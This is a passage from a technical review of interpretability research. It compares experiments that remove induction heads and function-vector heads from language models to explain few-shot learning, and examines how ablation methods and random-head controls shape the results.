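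Their results with ordinary labels are easier to reconcile with the recognition view. Removing 3% of induction heads from the same model lowered ten-shot accuracy on SST-2 by only 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues let the model answer freely, and found large losses on a set of tasks that includes SST-2 when they removed the induction heads they had identified. The scoring method could explain much of the difference between these results, but it can't explain the letter patterns.

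The two teams may have removed different heads. Both removed 3% of Llama-3-8B's heads in some tests, but one ranked the heads by attention on repeated random tokens and the other by attention to labels. Heads that find an exact earlier match may be more useful for choosing between "Foo" and "Bar" than heads that attend to labels indiscriminately. Neither team reports how many heads the two rankings share, though this would be easy to check.

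The same heads may also help with both recognition and learning. When only about 20% of answers are valid, accuracy can't exceed 20%, however well the model can still choose between the labels, so this limit could hide a loss of that ability. For example, if 10% of all answers are right and 20% are valid, the model is right half the time when it gives a label, which is no better than chance on a two-label task. Yang and colleagues could check for this loss by removing their induction heads and then comparing only the permitted labels, as Crosbie and Shutova did.

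Cho and colleagues' results favour this second explanation. They also took the most probable label as the model's answer, so invalid answers cannot explain the ten points that Llama-3-8B lost when they hid the labels from the query. Reading the labels must have helped the model choose between them, at least on some queries.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) provides more direct evidence from sentence classification with arbitrary labels in three models of three to four billion parameters. It measures the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one and ignores all other words. In Qwen3-4B, it identifies about 90 "reader" heads that compare the query's class with the class stored at each label and copy the labels that match. Removing 20 of these heads lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, about as much as the intact model's whole margin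 on similar prompts. Removing 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

Gao and Gao describe the readers as, in effect, induction heads that match classes instead of tokens. This description fits the idea of a looser kind of induction and is hard to reconcile with a role limited to recognition. But they did not select the readers by induction score. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the 16 heads with the highest scores on a general induction test raised the margin by about one nat. Those heads apparently kept the readers' attention on the start of the prompt and away from the labels. A head with a high induction score therefore does not necessarily help to choose the label, and the role of such heads may differ even between models from the same family.

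### Opposite effects of arbitrary labels

Crosbie and Shutova found that induction heads mattered much more when "Foo" and "Bar" replaced the ordinary labels, but Yang and colleagues found that recognition heads mattered much less when digits replaced the ordinary labels. If induction heads work mainly through recognition, the two label changes should have had similar effects.

The results do not directly contradict each other, because Yang and colleagues report the test with digit labels only for recognition heads and learning heads, not for induction heads. Induction heads might matter more in that test, as they did for Crosbie and Shutova. The similarity between induction heads and recognition heads would then hold only for ordinary labels.

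The way Yang and colleagues chose the recognition heads probably explains part of their result. They appear to have selected the heads using the original label words and then removed the same heads from prompts with digits as labels. There is no obvious reason why a head that writes towards "positive" and "negative" would affect 0 and 1, so other heads may have performed recognition instead. Scoring the heads again on the digit prompts and removing the new top 3% would show whether recognition had become less important or had only moved to different heads.

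This explanation is incomplete because recognition heads are not specific to one pair of words. In the three Llama models, removing the recognition heads chosen on SST-2 reduced accuracy to nearly zero on RTE and CB, whose labels are words such as "true" and "false". Related meanings might explain why these heads transfer to other words but not to digits. But removing them had a smaller effect on SNLI, which has the same three labels as CB, so the meaning of the labels cannot be the only factor.

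The most likely explanation for Crosbie and Shutova's result is that ordinary labels let the model choose by the words' meaning as well as by the examples. Gao and Gao separated these two influences by running the same prompts with ordinary labels and with those labels swapped. For example, if the margin is 5 nats with ordinary labels and 0.4 with swapped ones, half the sum (2.7) is the part that follows the examples, and half the difference (2.3) is the part that follows meaning. The two parts were about equal in all three models, and the part that follows meaning came largely from outside the heads Gao and Gao had identified. Arbitrary labels remove that part, so losing the heads that read the examples should do more harm than it does with ordinary labels.

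On this account, induction heads could help with recognition when the labels are ordinary words and with learning when they are arbitrary. The evidence so far comes from studies that used different heads, scoring methods and kinds of arbitrary label. A direct test would remove both teams' induction heads from Llama-3-8B and run the model with ordinary labels and with "Foo" and "Bar". It would report the share of valid answers and the accuracy among the permitted labels.

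## Which heads are removed, and how many

The teams that disagree about induction heads removed different heads. Each team ranked a model's heads by a score and disabled a share of them from the top of the list, so both the score and the share affect what the experiment tests. Crosbie and Shutova used only the induction score and disabled up to 3% of heads. Yin and Steinhardt also ranked heads by function vector (FV) score, disabled up to 20%, and argued that earlier studies had mixed induction heads with FV heads.

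### The argument for exclusion

The top function vector (FV) heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads rank similarly high on FV score. Removing many heads of one kind therefore also removes some of the strongest heads of the other. To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt spared heads that ranked in the top 2% on the other score. With those heads spared, removing induction heads from their larger models did little more harm to few-shot accuracy than removing random heads.

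There is good reason to run the experiment with exclusion, but the result leaves the shared heads unexplained. In a model with 1,024 heads, a head that ranks 15th for both induction and function vector (FV) scores is removed in neither test, because each test excludes the top heads from the other list. Comparing the results with and without exclusion can show that such heads matter, but not which of their two properties matters. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the harm to FV-like behaviour in some induction heads, but induction in some FV heads could equally explain it. A more informative test would leave the shared heads running and use attention knockout to block only their induction pattern.

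It is also unclear how many groups of heads an experimenter should spare. Yang, Cho and Inoue attribute the damage from removing induction heads to their overlap with high-ranking recognition heads, which would justify sparing the overlapping heads too. Sparing each further group will tend to make the remaining induction heads look less important, whether or not the spared heads were doing induction.

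Exclusion changes small removals less than the percentiles suggest. In the seven models where the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of FV heads don't overlap, removing 1% or 2% of heads disables the same heads with or without exclusion. This helps Yin and Steinhardt in one respect, because even without exclusion, any harm from removing the top 2% of FV heads in those models can't come from losing the top 2% of induction heads.

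The small overlap between induction heads and FV heads also limits how much exclusion can explain Crosbie and Shutova's result. Even in the other five models, a list of the top 20 induction heads and a list of the top 20 FV heads would share no more than three. If Llama-3-8B is similar, at most about three of the ten heads that Crosbie and Shutova removed were top FV heads. For these to explain the result, they would have to account for most of the lost accuracy on letter patterns. That is possible, because single heads sometimes matter a great deal. One could check by computing FV scores for the ten heads, replacing any that rank in the top 2%, and running the letter tasks again.

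Removing induction heads can still have an effect when those that are also top FV heads are excluded. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that runs some layers more than once. In all three, removing FV heads lowered few-shot scores more than removing induction heads. But when more heads were removed, removing induction heads that were not top FV heads hurt the other two models more than the ordinary one. The study concludes that both kinds of head help models use context.

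### From percentages to heads

The same percentage can mean very different numbers of heads. These are approximate counts for some of the models in the dispute:

| Model | All heads | 1% | 2% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 48 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 4 | 8 | 77 |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 1 | 3 | 26 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 10 | 20 | 205 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 12 | 24 | 240 |
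| Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | 10 | 20 | 205 |

Larger models do not always have more heads. Pythia 1B has a third as many as Pythia 410M, but each head's internal vectors are four times as long (256 numbers instead of 64). Removing 2% of the heads takes away a similar share of the attention capacity in both models. However, this disables eight heads in Pythia 410M and only three in Pythia 1B, so a single unusual head has more influence on the result for Pythia 1B.

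In the largest removals, most of the heads removed as "induction heads" are hardly induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt treat the top 2% as the representative set, to separate it from a long tail of heads that perform neither the induction nor the FV function. By that standard, only 20 of the 205 heads in a 20% removal from Pythia 6.9B are induction heads, and the other 185 are included only because they come next in the ranking. The same is true of a 20% removal of FV heads. Experiments with removals this large test largely how well the model does without a fifth of its heads.

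In Llama-3-8B, only about 3% of heads reach an induction score of 0.3, so a head at the 90th or even the 95th percentile scores below that. If the distribution is similar in other models, a typical FV head ranks high for induction but has a modest score. Most of the mixing of FV and induction heads that exclusion corrects would then occur well after the strong induction heads have been removed, so we would give the first two or three percent of each accuracy curve much more weight than the rest.

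### How many heads carry induction

A small removal has the opposite risk, which is that it leaves enough induction heads in place to do the work. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, measured how many heads a model has to lose before it stops copying. The test used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens in which a random pair A B appears once and A returns at the end. The model is right if it ranks B above every other token. For Pythia 410M, the results depended heavily on which heads Xu removed:

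| Heads removed | Copying accuracy | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | |
| 6 heads whose output varied most with the content | 2.1% | 43% |
| 3 heads with an induction pattern | 0.85% | 77% |
| 8 heads with selectivity of at least 100 | 0.10% | 97% |
| 11 heads with selectivity of at least 50 | 0.0% | 100% |

Selectivity compares a head's attention to the token after the earlier match with its baseline attention to other tokens. Eleven of the 384 heads passed the selectivity threshold of 50, and removing all eleven eliminated copying.

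Xu chose the six heads behind the 43% figure with a general measure of how varied a head's output is. They were not the top six induction heads, and most of them attend to the current token or the one before it. The figures of 43% for six heads and 100% for eleven therefore don't show a steady decline as more induction heads are removed. Removing three better-chosen heads did more damage than removing those six. One of the eleven, a head in layer 11, attends mainly to the first token of the text and would not count as an induction head if each head had only one label. Removing it alone cut copying by half.

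Xu interprets the results to mean that Pythia 410M spreads induction over more heads than a smaller model does, and that each head is less selective. This pattern did not continue in the models with a billion active parameters. Removing three heads from Pythia 1B lowered copying accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25%, and removing six lowered it to 0.05%. In OLMo 1B, an open model from another developer, removing only two of the 256 heads lowered it from 1.00% to 0.05%.

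These experiments measure copying, not few-shot accuracy, and the intact models did poorly on the test. Pythia 410M got about 74 of the 2,000 sequences right, so its 100% loss is only about 74 answers. The scoring is also strict, because a model that still gives B a far higher probability than before gets no credit if another token is slightly more probable.

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Wang (2026) repeated a block of 128 random tokens and measured the gain from copying as the drop in the model's loss from the first copy to the second. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 144 heads, replacing the outputs of the five recognised induction heads with averages removed 60.8% of this gain. Doing the same to a group of 30 heads that included those five removed 94.7%, while random groups with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%.

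Wang concludes that the other 25 heads, which have almost no effect when removed one at a time, contain redundant mechanisms for induction. Some of them may instead supply information that the five depend on, since Wang grouped the heads by how strongly one head's output matches what another reads. Either way, this model keeps a good part of its ability to copy after the top five heads (3.5%) are removed. A removal that does not reduce few-shot accuracy is therefore stronger evidence against induction if the experimenter also reports how much copying survived. In Pythia 410M, removing eight heads (2%) would apparently eliminate nearly all of that ability, at least by Xu's measure.

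The choice of random heads for comparison needs similar care. When Xu removed 11 random heads from Pythia 1B, drawn from the same layers as the induction heads, copying accuracy rose from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight further draws gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%, with a mean of 8.02%. A single draw would have been misleading in that model, though in OLMo 1B the draws differed by only about one percentage point.

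*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a control that draws heads at random, excluding the top 300 by induction score. This keeps induction heads out of the comparison group, but in a model with 1,024 heads it would also exclude most of the top FV heads, which tend to rank between 50th and 100th for induction. Removing induction heads would then seem more harmful, relative to the control, than it would relative to a fair sample of the model's other heads.

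### Choosing heads by pattern or by effect

Even when equal numbers of heads are removed, the comparison favours FV heads, because the FV score ranks heads by their effect on few-shot tasks, while the induction score ranks them by attention pattern. Suppose 100 heads in a model help with few-shot tasks, half of them through some form of induction. Ranking by effect finds the 20 most useful heads, while ranking by attention pattern finds 20 that may include some with no effect on the tasks. Removing the first 20 should do more harm, even though half of the useful heads rely on induction.

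Yin and Steinhardt partly answer this objection by applying exclusion in both directions and measuring accuracy on tasks they had not used for scoring. Holding out tasks guards against selecting heads that suit one task by chance, but a fair comparison would also require ranking induction heads by their effect.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, came closer to such a ranking. They gave Llama-3-70B prompts in which three words follow a simple rule, such as this one:

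```
lamp^river^lamp
stone^cup^stone
fish^door^
```

The answer is "fish" because the third word repeats the first. Under the other rule they used, the third word repeats the second, so the answer would be "door". The words are arbitrary, so copying the word that followed an earlier "door" does not help. With two examples, the model was right 95% of the time.

To find the heads that carry the rule, the team ran the model on a prompt that used one rule and replaced a head's output at the last token with its output from a prompt that used the other. They built the two prompts so that each example ended in the same word, and only that word's role differed. If the replacement moved the model towards the other rule's answer, the head evidently carried the rule. They call the heads with the largest effects *symbolic induction heads* because they seem to predict which role comes next (the first word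 or the second), and later "retrieval heads" look up the word in that role.

Across all heads, this score had a correlation of 0.82 with the FV score and only 0.13 with the induction score. The team concludes that symbolic induction heads and FV heads are essentially the same heads, and that ordinary induction heads are a separate set. The first conclusion is likely to be broadly right, but the scores agree partly because both measure a head's causal effect at the last token and the team computed the FV scores on the same two rules. The low correlation is not enough to support the second conclusion. Most heads score close to zero on both measures, so the correlation depends on a few high scorers, and comparing the highest-scoring heads on each measure would be more informative. Yin and Steinhardt avoided relying on correlations across all heads for this reason.

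*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested the connection by intervening in Gemma 2-2B, a smaller model with 208 heads. Without examples, the model followed the first rule 1% of the time. Adding a function vector for the rule raised this to 86%. When seven symbolic induction heads were also switched off, accuracy was still 65% for the first rule and stayed at 89% for the other. Switching off nine retrieval heads instead lowered accuracy to 13% for the first rule and 29% for the other. The function vector could therefore replace most of what the symbolic induction heads contribute, as one would expect if those heads normally produce it. The model still needed the retrieval heads, which come later, to turn the rule into a word.

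However, choosing heads by effect does not always lead to FV heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* used a similar intervention to find heads that help a model learn "off-by-one addition", where the answer to every sum in the examples is one too high. At the equals sign, each of these heads writes a different piece of the instruction to add one. The study also calls this a form of induction, but found no overlap between these heads and the FV heads.

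The usual induction score could miss heads that copy more loosely. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies "concept induction heads" by their causal effect on copying words that consist of several tokens. These heads attend to the end of the word to be copied, whereas the induction score measures attention to the token directly after the match. The standard test also uses random tokens, which rarely form words, so it reveals little about what these heads do.

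The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as an induction head. If only heads that match exact tokens count, the evidence that FV heads matter more is fairly strong for the tasks Yin and Steinhardt used. Olsson and colleagues' looser version of the hypothesis also includes heads that match roles or categories and predict what came next. Some FV heads probably fit that definition, so any accuracy lost by removing them would also be evidence for induction.

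### FV heads that suppress the right answer

Removing a group of heads measures only their combined effect, and the heads in a group may work against one another. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found such opposition among candidate function-vector (FV) heads in three Pythia models. Each prompt contains four pairs of digits labelled A or B by a hidden rule (for example, A whenever the digits add up to more than 7), then a fifth pair without a label. One family of rules compares the two digits with each other, or compares the digits or their sum with a threshold. The other depends on whether the sum is divisible by a certain number.

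Wang first looked for heads whose direct contribution to the answer was large or depended on the examples' labels. Wang then changed the rule while keeping the query the same, and tested whether each head moved the model towards or away from the original rule's answer. Heads that supported the right answer by at least 5% of the total change are "writers", and heads that opposed it by at least that much are "cancellers". Across the six combinations of model and rule family, Wang counted 54 writers and 27 cancellers, with some heads appearing in both families.

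Wang then set each group's outputs to zero on 500 new prompts. The table gives the change in the margin between the right and wrong labels, in nats, and the accuracy before and after removing the cancellers:

| Rules and model | Margin, writers removed | Margin, cancellers removed | Margin, both removed | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, cancellers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
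| Comparison, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Comparison, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Divisibility, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| Divisibility, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Divisibility, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

In the first row, removing all 14 heads together would have left the average margin unchanged, and a researcher might have concluded that the heads did nothing. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy in every row, by 2.4 to 6.8 points. But the models were only slightly better than a coin toss before any heads were removed, so it is unclear whether heads count against the right answer as much in tasks that a model does well.

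Ranking heads by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, gave erratic results. Across the three models combined, the 20 heads with the largest effects on the comparison rules included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the divisibility rules, they included 1 of the 13 cancellers and 16 of the 27 writers. The importance score that Bansal and colleagues used on OPT-66B also ignores direction, so it could mix writers and cancellers in the same way.

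Wang did not choose these heads by the usual FV score, and acknowledges that their overlap with FV heads is unknown. The usual score is signed, so a head that lowers the probability of right answers on the scoring tasks would rank near the bottom. That should keep most cancellers for those tasks off the FV list. But the roles change between tasks. In Pythia 410M, removing the cancellers for the comparison rules *lowered* the score of the right answer by 1.56 nats on an antonym task. Heads like these could have a high FV score on antonyms and still lower the score of the right answer on another task.

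Induction heads may also be a mix of helpful and harmful heads. Gao and Gao found that removing high-scoring induction heads from Llama-3.2-3B raised the margin, while Crosbie and Shutova found large losses in Llama-3-8B. When removing induction heads does no more harm than removing random heads, as in Yin and Steinhardt's larger models, the induction heads may have no effect on those tasks, or some may help while others hurt. Removing the helpful and harmful heads separately, and testing both groups on new prompts as Wang did, would distinguish these cases.

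## What replaces a removed head

Removing a head means replacing its output with another vector, which the later layers then process. Two experimenters can therefore remove the same heads and get different results if they use different replacements. If accuracy falls, the model may have lost information it needed, or the replacement may have disrupted the later layers.

### Zeros and averages

Suppose a head writes two numbers. The first is 5 on every prompt, and the second is 1 when the right label is "Foo" and −1 when it is "Bar", so the output is either (5, 1) or (5, −1). Zero ablation replaces the output with (0, 0), which removes both numbers. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output, which is (5, 0) over an equal mix of "Foo" and "Bar" prompts, so it removes only the number that depends on the prompt.

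Losing the 5 could still do harm, because the later layers were trained with that 5 always present and may work badly without it. The usual objection to zeros is that they push the model into states that never occur in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. Yin and Steinhardt use averages for this reason. Averages only reduce the problem, though, since the head in the example never writes (5, 0) either.

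*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes a side effect of removing a head. Before a model makes its prediction, it divides the final vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the vector, so the division enlarges whatever is left. For one head in Pythia 160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the vector shrank 100% of the time when the head's output was replaced with zeros, 98.75% when it was replaced with an average, and 90.66% when it was replaced with the head's output from an unrelated text (resample ablation).

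For a head in the last layer, the score of the correct token changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\, d$$

where $z$ is the token's original score, $S$ and $S'$ are the vector's size before and after the removal, and $d$ is the change in the head's own contribution. Suppose the score is 15, the head contributed 0.2 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is about −0.20, so the score rises by about 0.1. The head supported the right token, yet removing it seems to help. Rushing and Nanda saw zeros produce increases of this kind in another last-layer head.

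This final rescaling multiplies every token's score by the same factor, so it can't by itself change which token scores highest. It should therefore distort losses and probabilities more than accuracy, which most of the few-shot studies measure. But models also rescale the vector before each earlier layer, and changes there can affect the answer.

### Which prompts the average comes from

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean ablation removes information that varies across the reference prompts and keeps information that is constant. One of their test sentences is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which should continue with "Mary". Averaging over similar sentences with three different names can keep the information that a name comes next, but not which name. They conclude that the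 task a model's remaining parts must perform depends partly on the ablation method. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared used quite the same method.

The choice of text to average over matters for the dispute because Yin and Steinhardt average a head's output over few-shot prompts, while Crosbie and Shutova average it over passages of ordinary English from the MNLI dataset. Crosbie and Shutova also cut the stored averages to the length of each prompt, so each position apparently gets its own average.

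To see what difference this could make, suppose that the first number in the example is 5 on few-shot prompts but only 2 in ordinary sentences. The extra 3 might tell later layers that the text is a list of examples and an answer is due. On a prompt where the head writes (5, 1), each method takes away a different amount:

| Replacement | Vector put in place | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | (0, 0) | (5, 1) |
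| Average over ordinary sentences | (2, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Average over few-shot prompts | (5, 0) | (0, 1) |

Replacing a head's output with its average over few-shot prompts preserves whatever the head does on every such prompt. We might therefore expect Crosbie and Shutova's removals to do more harm than Yin and Steinhardt's, even with the same heads, model and task, and their results do differ in that direction.

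The choice of prompts matters especially for FV heads, because a function vector is itself a sum of average outputs on few-shot prompts. If an experimenter averaged over prompts for the task being tested, mean ablation would restore each FV head's share of the function vector. Yin and Steinhardt describe an average across all their tasks, which blends the vectors for translation, antonyms and other tasks. The blend evidently did not help the model much, since removing FV heads still greatly lowered accuracy.

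Neither team reran its experiments with the other's kind of average to test the effect of the reference prompts, though this would be simple to do for the letter tasks in Llama-3-8B. The closest either team came was comparing its own average with zeros as the replacement for a removed head.

### The two robustness checks

Yin and Steinhardt's findings also held when they replaced a head's output with zeros or with the output of another randomly chosen head, though they show this only in plots. The other head's output is a vector the model actually produces, but it can add information that the removed head would never have produced.

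Replacing a head's output with zeros also removes what the head does on every few-shot prompt, which the few-shot average could preserve. If the average had hidden a large role for induction heads, zeros should have done more harm, so the results with zeros are some evidence against such a role. But Yin and Steinhardt don't mention excluding the top FV heads from removal when they describe this check. Their finding that removing induction heads does little harm when the top FV heads stay in place may therefore rest on mean ablation alone, and it is the result that most needs checking.

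Crosbie and Shutova report their results with zeros in full in an appendix. These are the accuracies for Llama-3-8B after removing induction heads, in percent, with 20 examples for the four-way tasks and ten for the others:

| Task | Intact | 1%, mean | 1%, zeros | 3%, mean | 3%, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 59.5 | 51.5 | 54.3 |
| Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 52.9 | 58.1 |
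| Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 53.1 | 50.7 | 50.3 |
| Fruit/furniture, binary | 99.4 | 96.2 | 96.4 | 69.4 | 79.2 |
| Vegetable/body part, binary | 99.4 | 94.9 | 95.3 | 67.2 | 77.2 |
| Fruit/furniture, four-way | 78.3 | 55.2 | 59.7 | 40.8 | 44.8 |
| Vegetable/body part, four-way | 81.3 | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.3 | 46.5 |

When 1% of heads are removed, the two methods give accuracies within two points of each other on the letter tasks and the binary word tasks. The choice between them therefore does not explain the large losses on letter patterns.

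Removing 3% of heads lowers accuracy on the binary word tasks by about ten points less with zeros than with averages, the opposite of what the objection to zeros implies. Perhaps averages from ordinary sentences are themselves misleading in a few-shot prompt. In InternLM2-20B, zeros do slightly more harm than averages on some tasks. For example, removing 3% of that model's heads lowers accuracy on Repetition to 68.7% with zeros and 72.5% with averages.

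Averages and zeros also give mostly similar results on the language tasks with arbitrary labels. In Llama-3-8B, removing 1% of induction heads lowers accuracy on SST-2 to 70.7% with averages and 72.8% with zeros. An exception is ETHOS in InternLM2-20B, where the same removal lowers accuracy by 14.2 points with averages but only 7.7 with zeros.

### The least harmful constant

Replacing a head's output with zeros and replacing it with an average could both overstate the harm of removing the head, so agreement between the two methods does not prove that either is right. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways a replacement can hurt a model. The first, "deletion", is the loss of information about the prompt, and only this part of the harm reflects what the model loses without the head. The second, "spoofing", is the addition of false information, which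 either makes one prompt look like another or contradicts what the rest of the model has computed.

Their method, optimal ablation, looks for the constant vector that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction on prompt $x$, $M(x; a)$ is its prediction with the head's output set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. Li and Janson start from the head's average output and adjust it by gradient descent.

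No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less harm than the best constant, $a^*$. Zeros and averages are constants, so they can at best match it. Resample ablation draws a vector at random, so its expected harm is an average over many constants, none of which does less harm than $a^*$. Suppose the loss rises by 0.9 with zeros, 0.3 with the average output and 0.1 with $a^*$. None of the three carries information about the current prompt, so the extra 0.8 from zeros and 0.2 from the average must come from spoofing.

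These made-up numbers are close to the ratios that Li and Janson measured in the smallest GPT-2. They replaced one attention head or MLP layer at a time on sentences like the one about John and Mary:

| Replacement | Harm relative to the best constant | Agreement with changed-name test |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 9.0 times | 0.59 |
| Output on another prompt | 5.6 times | 0.83 |
| Average output | 3.0 times | 0.83 |
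| Best constant | 1 | 0.91 |

The middle column shows the median component. The last column compares each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from a more careful test, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings. Replacing outputs with zeros therefore changes both which components look important and how important they look.

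The ratios may not apply to the few-shot dispute, because they describe how removing a single component changes the model's predictions, while the few-shot studies remove groups of heads and count correct answers. Neither Crosbie and Shutova nor Yin and Steinhardt used optimal ablation, which would be a demanding test of the letter-task results. If accuracy on Repetition stayed near 60% even with the least harmful constants, spoofing could not explain the loss.

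Optimal ablation could make FV heads look unimportant if an experimenter fitted the constants to a single task. The best constant for each head might well be its contribution to that task's function vector, in which case the model would do well without the heads computing anything. Fitting one set of constants across many tasks would reduce this problem.

### When later layers compensate

Even a well-chosen replacement can give a misleading result, because the rest of the model may respond to the removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer directly raised or lowered the score of the model's original answer.

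In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was removed, which the researchers called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

The two changes call for different interpretations of an ablation. Suppose an attention layer adds 1.0 to the right answer's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.3. If another attention layer added back the other 0.7 after the removal, the intact model relied on the first layer for the full 1.0, and the ablation understates that layer's importance. If an MLP layer was already cancelling 0.7 of the contribution in the intact model, the net contribution was only 0.3, and the ablation measures it correctly.

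Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect, which they call self-repair, after removing single heads from models in several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, and running them on ordinary text. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. They attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to the rescaling described above, which doesn't involve another component taking over.

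Self-repair could help explain why Yin and Steinhardt saw so little harm when they removed induction heads but spared FV heads. The spared heads tend to rank high for induction, which makes them plausible substitutes. However, Rushing and Nanda mention that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to be repaired, though they call this evidence anecdotal. Neither study of self-repair measured few-shot accuracy. Comparing the FV heads' outputs before and after removing the induction heads would show whether the outputs change in a way that compensates.

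Removing many similar heads at once should reduce compensation by the remaining heads, since it also removes some of the likely substitutes. Olsson and colleagues' method of freezing the attention weights also blocks one form of compensation by preventing later heads from attending to different tokens.

### When other heads depend on the removed one

Removing a head can also stop later heads from working properly, which Rushing and Nanda call "downstream breakage". This makes the removed head's direct contribution to the answer look larger than it is.

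*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* gives an example from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The prompts consist of short blocks that contain the same tokens in different orders, such as "b c a" and "c b a". The token "c" is followed by "a" in the first block and "b" in the second, so an induction head needs information about which kind of block it is in to attend to the right token.

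The researchers zeroed one head in layer 13 and examined the effect on an induction head in the next layer. The layer-13 head attends to the previous token, and its output also encodes whether the current block is the same kind as the last one. With the layer-13 head zeroed, the induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, but it almost completely lost its ability to select those from the right kind of block. An experimenter who measured only final accuracy would attribute the induction head's error to the layer-13 head.

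How serious this is depends on why the later head fails. If the later head depends on information from the earlier one, the loss of accuracy is real but should be attributed to both heads. If it fails only because the replacement gives it unfamiliar input, the loss is an artefact, and a less disruptive replacement should reduce it.

Crosbie and Shutova's results may overstate how much the removed heads contribute directly to few-shot accuracy. One of the five heads with the highest induction scores in Llama-3-8B is in layer 2, so nearly thirty later layers could depend on it. Some of the accuracy lost on letter patterns may therefore come from later heads failing to find or copy the label. Attention knockout does not rule this out, because blocking a head's attention also changes the output it passes to later layers.

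In Yin and Steinhardt's larger models, this kind of breakage seems limited. Removing the other induction heads did not sharply lower accuracy, which suggests that the top FV heads do not rely heavily on them, though the model may have compensated in some other way.

### Choosing the random heads

A random-head control partly protects against these problems, because the random heads receive the same replacement and removing them can also trigger compensation or breakage. But how much of either occurs probably depends on how many layers follow the head. This is another reason to match the random heads to the induction heads by layer, as Crosbie and Shutova's main control does.

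Their earlier control, for the experiments with zeros, took heads from any layer except the last. Here are the results of both for Llama-3-8B with 1% of heads removed. The last two columns give our calculation of how many points lower accuracy is after removing induction heads than after removing random ones:

| Task | Random heads, same layers, mean | Random heads, any layer, zeros | Gap, same layers, mean | Gap, any layer, zeros |
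|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 85.9 | 90.3 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| Recursion | 86.5 | 91.5 | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| Centre-embedding | 74.6 | 81.6 | 21.6 | 28.5 |
| Fruit/furniture, four-way | 76.5 | 71.9 | 21.3 | 12.2 |
| Vegetable/body part, four-way | 76.0 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 12.5 |

On the letter tasks, removing random heads from the same layers as the induction heads hurts accuracy more than removing random heads from any layer, so the unmatched control exaggerates the difference between induction heads and other heads. On the four-way word tasks, the unmatched control hurts accuracy more, and the gap between induction and random heads falls from about 20 points to 12. Induction heads matter more than random heads in every row of the table. The table doesn't separate the effect of the choice of layers from the effect of the replacement, because Crosbie and Shutova changed both at once.

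Yin and Steinhardt describe their main control only as randomly sampled heads. In a separate check, they took the random heads from one layer at a time. This check is informative for small removals, because all ten heads in a 1% removal from Pythia 6.9B can come from the chosen layer. But a layer has only 32 heads, so a 20% removal takes the whole layer and 173 heads from elsewhere, which makes the choice of layer matter much less.

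Yin and Steinhardt spare the top FV heads when they remove induction heads, but they do not say whether their random control does the same. If it does not, removing 205 of 1,024 heads at random takes away four of the top 20 FV heads on average, while removing 205 induction heads with exclusion takes away none. Random removal would then do extra harm, making induction heads look less important by comparison. The effect should be negligible for removals of 1% or 2%, but at 20% it could hide a real contribution from induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* uses a more careful control, choosing random heads only from those that do not score even moderately high on the property under study. The equivalent for Yin and Steinhardt's experiment would be to draw the random heads only from outside the top 2% by FV score, and from the same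 layers as the induction heads.

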